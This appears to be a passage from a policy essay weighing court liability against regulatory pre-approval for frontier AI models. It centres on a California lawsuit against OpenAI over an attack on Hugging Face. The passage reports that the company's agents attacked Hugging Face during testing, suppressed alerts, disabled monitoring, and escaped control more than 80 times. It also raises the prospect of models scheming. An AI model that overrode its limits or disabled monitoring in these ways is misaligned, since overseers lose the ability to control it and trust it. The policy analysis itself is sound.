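Where no regulator has to approve a model, the courts may still punish a company for what the model does. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards, which he calls a public nuisance. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) describes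 a second claim, under a state law against unfair and unlawful business practices.

In an ordinary civil case, the state has to show that its claims are more likely true than not, so OpenAI has no duty to prove that its models are safe. In a public nuisance case, California courts also ask whether the interference with the public's rights is substantial and unreasonable, which involves weighing the seriousness of the harm against the usefulness of the conduct. OpenAI could therefore point to everything its models do well.

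*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". To prove that, he needs evidence of what OpenAI knew, and most of it is inside the company. His complaint alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas with "a smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI replies that it has published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified. No court has yet decided who is right.

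Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. Bonta cites the company's October disclosure that agents working inside it had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Other companies may decide to publish less as a result. Greenblatt's risk reports depend on companies volunteering such facts. Lawmakers who want both candour and liability may therefore need to protect honest disclosures, or punish concealment more heavily than the original failure.

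Liability also gives companies too little reason for caution when victims rarely win. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $2 billion in damage, an expected loss of $20 million, and a safeguard costing $8 million would remove the danger. If the victims could trace the harm to the model and win their case only one time in four, the company would expect to pay

1% × 25% × $2 billion = $5 million

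The company would save money by leaving the safeguard out, even though the safeguard's value to society is more than twice its price. Courts could correct this by multiplying damages by four, but only until the damages bankrupt the company. A catastrophe on the scale that worries Yudkowsky might leave no court to award them.

Bonta's suit also asks the court to change how OpenAI works before something worse happens, but his office began investigating after the Hugging Face attack. Liability works best when a harm is large enough to justify a lawsuit but small enough for the defendant to pay for.

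### Whether companies should need approval first

A law could reverse the default by forbidding a company to release a frontier model until a regulator had accepted its evidence, as happens with new drugs. The case for doing so starts from the two mistakes a regulator can make. Let q be the probability, once all the evidence is in, that the model is dangerous. Let L be the loss from releasing a dangerous model and C the loss from holding back a safe one. Holding the model back is then better if

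q × L > (1 − q) × C

which is the same as

q > C / (C + L)

If releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, the regulator should hold a model back whenever the probability that it is dangerous is above about 1%. If the worst outcome is that a chatbot flatters people, and that would be only a tenth as bad as delaying a safe model, the regulator should hold it back only when the probability is above 91%. A 20% probability would justify stopping the first model and releasing the second. A single default for all AI systems would therefore be wrong for many of them, and supporters of requiring approval usually want it only for the most capable systems.

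This arithmetic shows when to hold a model back, but a government could act on it without requiring approval in advance. The better argument for requiring approval is that it pushes the company to look for evidence of danger, which the company is best able to find. Suppose a proper search for dangerous abilities would cost the chatbot's maker $5 million and take two months. If release is the default, the company can skip the search and sell the chatbot anyway, which also avoids finding something that might delay the sale. If approval is required, the company must do the search before it can sell the chatbot.

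The main argument against approval is that regulators do not know what evidence to ask for. Nobody can yet show with high confidence that a very capable model is not scheming. A regulator that insisted on such proof would approve nothing, and one under pressure to approve something might accept a document that only looks like proof. Accepting such a document could be worse than having no regulator, because customers would trust the approval and the company could use it in its defence in court. The rules might also stay in force after the science behind them is out of date, which is one side of Carnegie's evidence dilemma. A test that was sensible in 2026 may be useless by 2028, while companies are still spending money to pass it.

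Officials may also be too cautious. The public will blame a regulator for an attack carried out with a model it approved, but few people will know which security flaws defenders would have fixed with a model it delayed. Large companies can afford a long review more easily than small companies can, so requiring approval could also protect the companies already ahead.

Release may also be the wrong moment to check. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a rule about releases would not have stopped them. A company can also use an unreleased model for months to write code and train its successor. To cover such cases, a regulator would have to approve training runs or internal use. That would require far more access and interrupt research much more often. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would apply to internal models without requiring approval for each one, but they would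 work only if an official learned of the danger in time.

Regulators may not be able to tell whether the safety evidence is good enough, which is a serious objection to requiring approval before release. But if they cannot, the developer probably cannot either, and making release the default lets the developer act on its guess. That is tolerable for a product it can withdraw. For a model that might help someone start an epidemic, or whose weights nobody can take back once they are released, the lack of a good test is a reason to wait. Requiring approval is hardest to defend in the many cases in between, where a few months' delay has real drawbacks and any harm would be serious but recoverable.

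Even a law that required approval would need a rule for what happens when the regulator hasn't decided. If the chatbot's maker could release it after 30 days without a decision, the regulator would have only that long to find the danger, and the company could use up the time by sending in 5,000 pages and answering questions slowly. If no decision meant refusal, an understaffed regulator could keep a safe model off the market for a year without finding anything wrong with it. Pausing the 30 days whenever the company owed the regulator an answer would deal with the first problem. The second would require enough staff to read the file.
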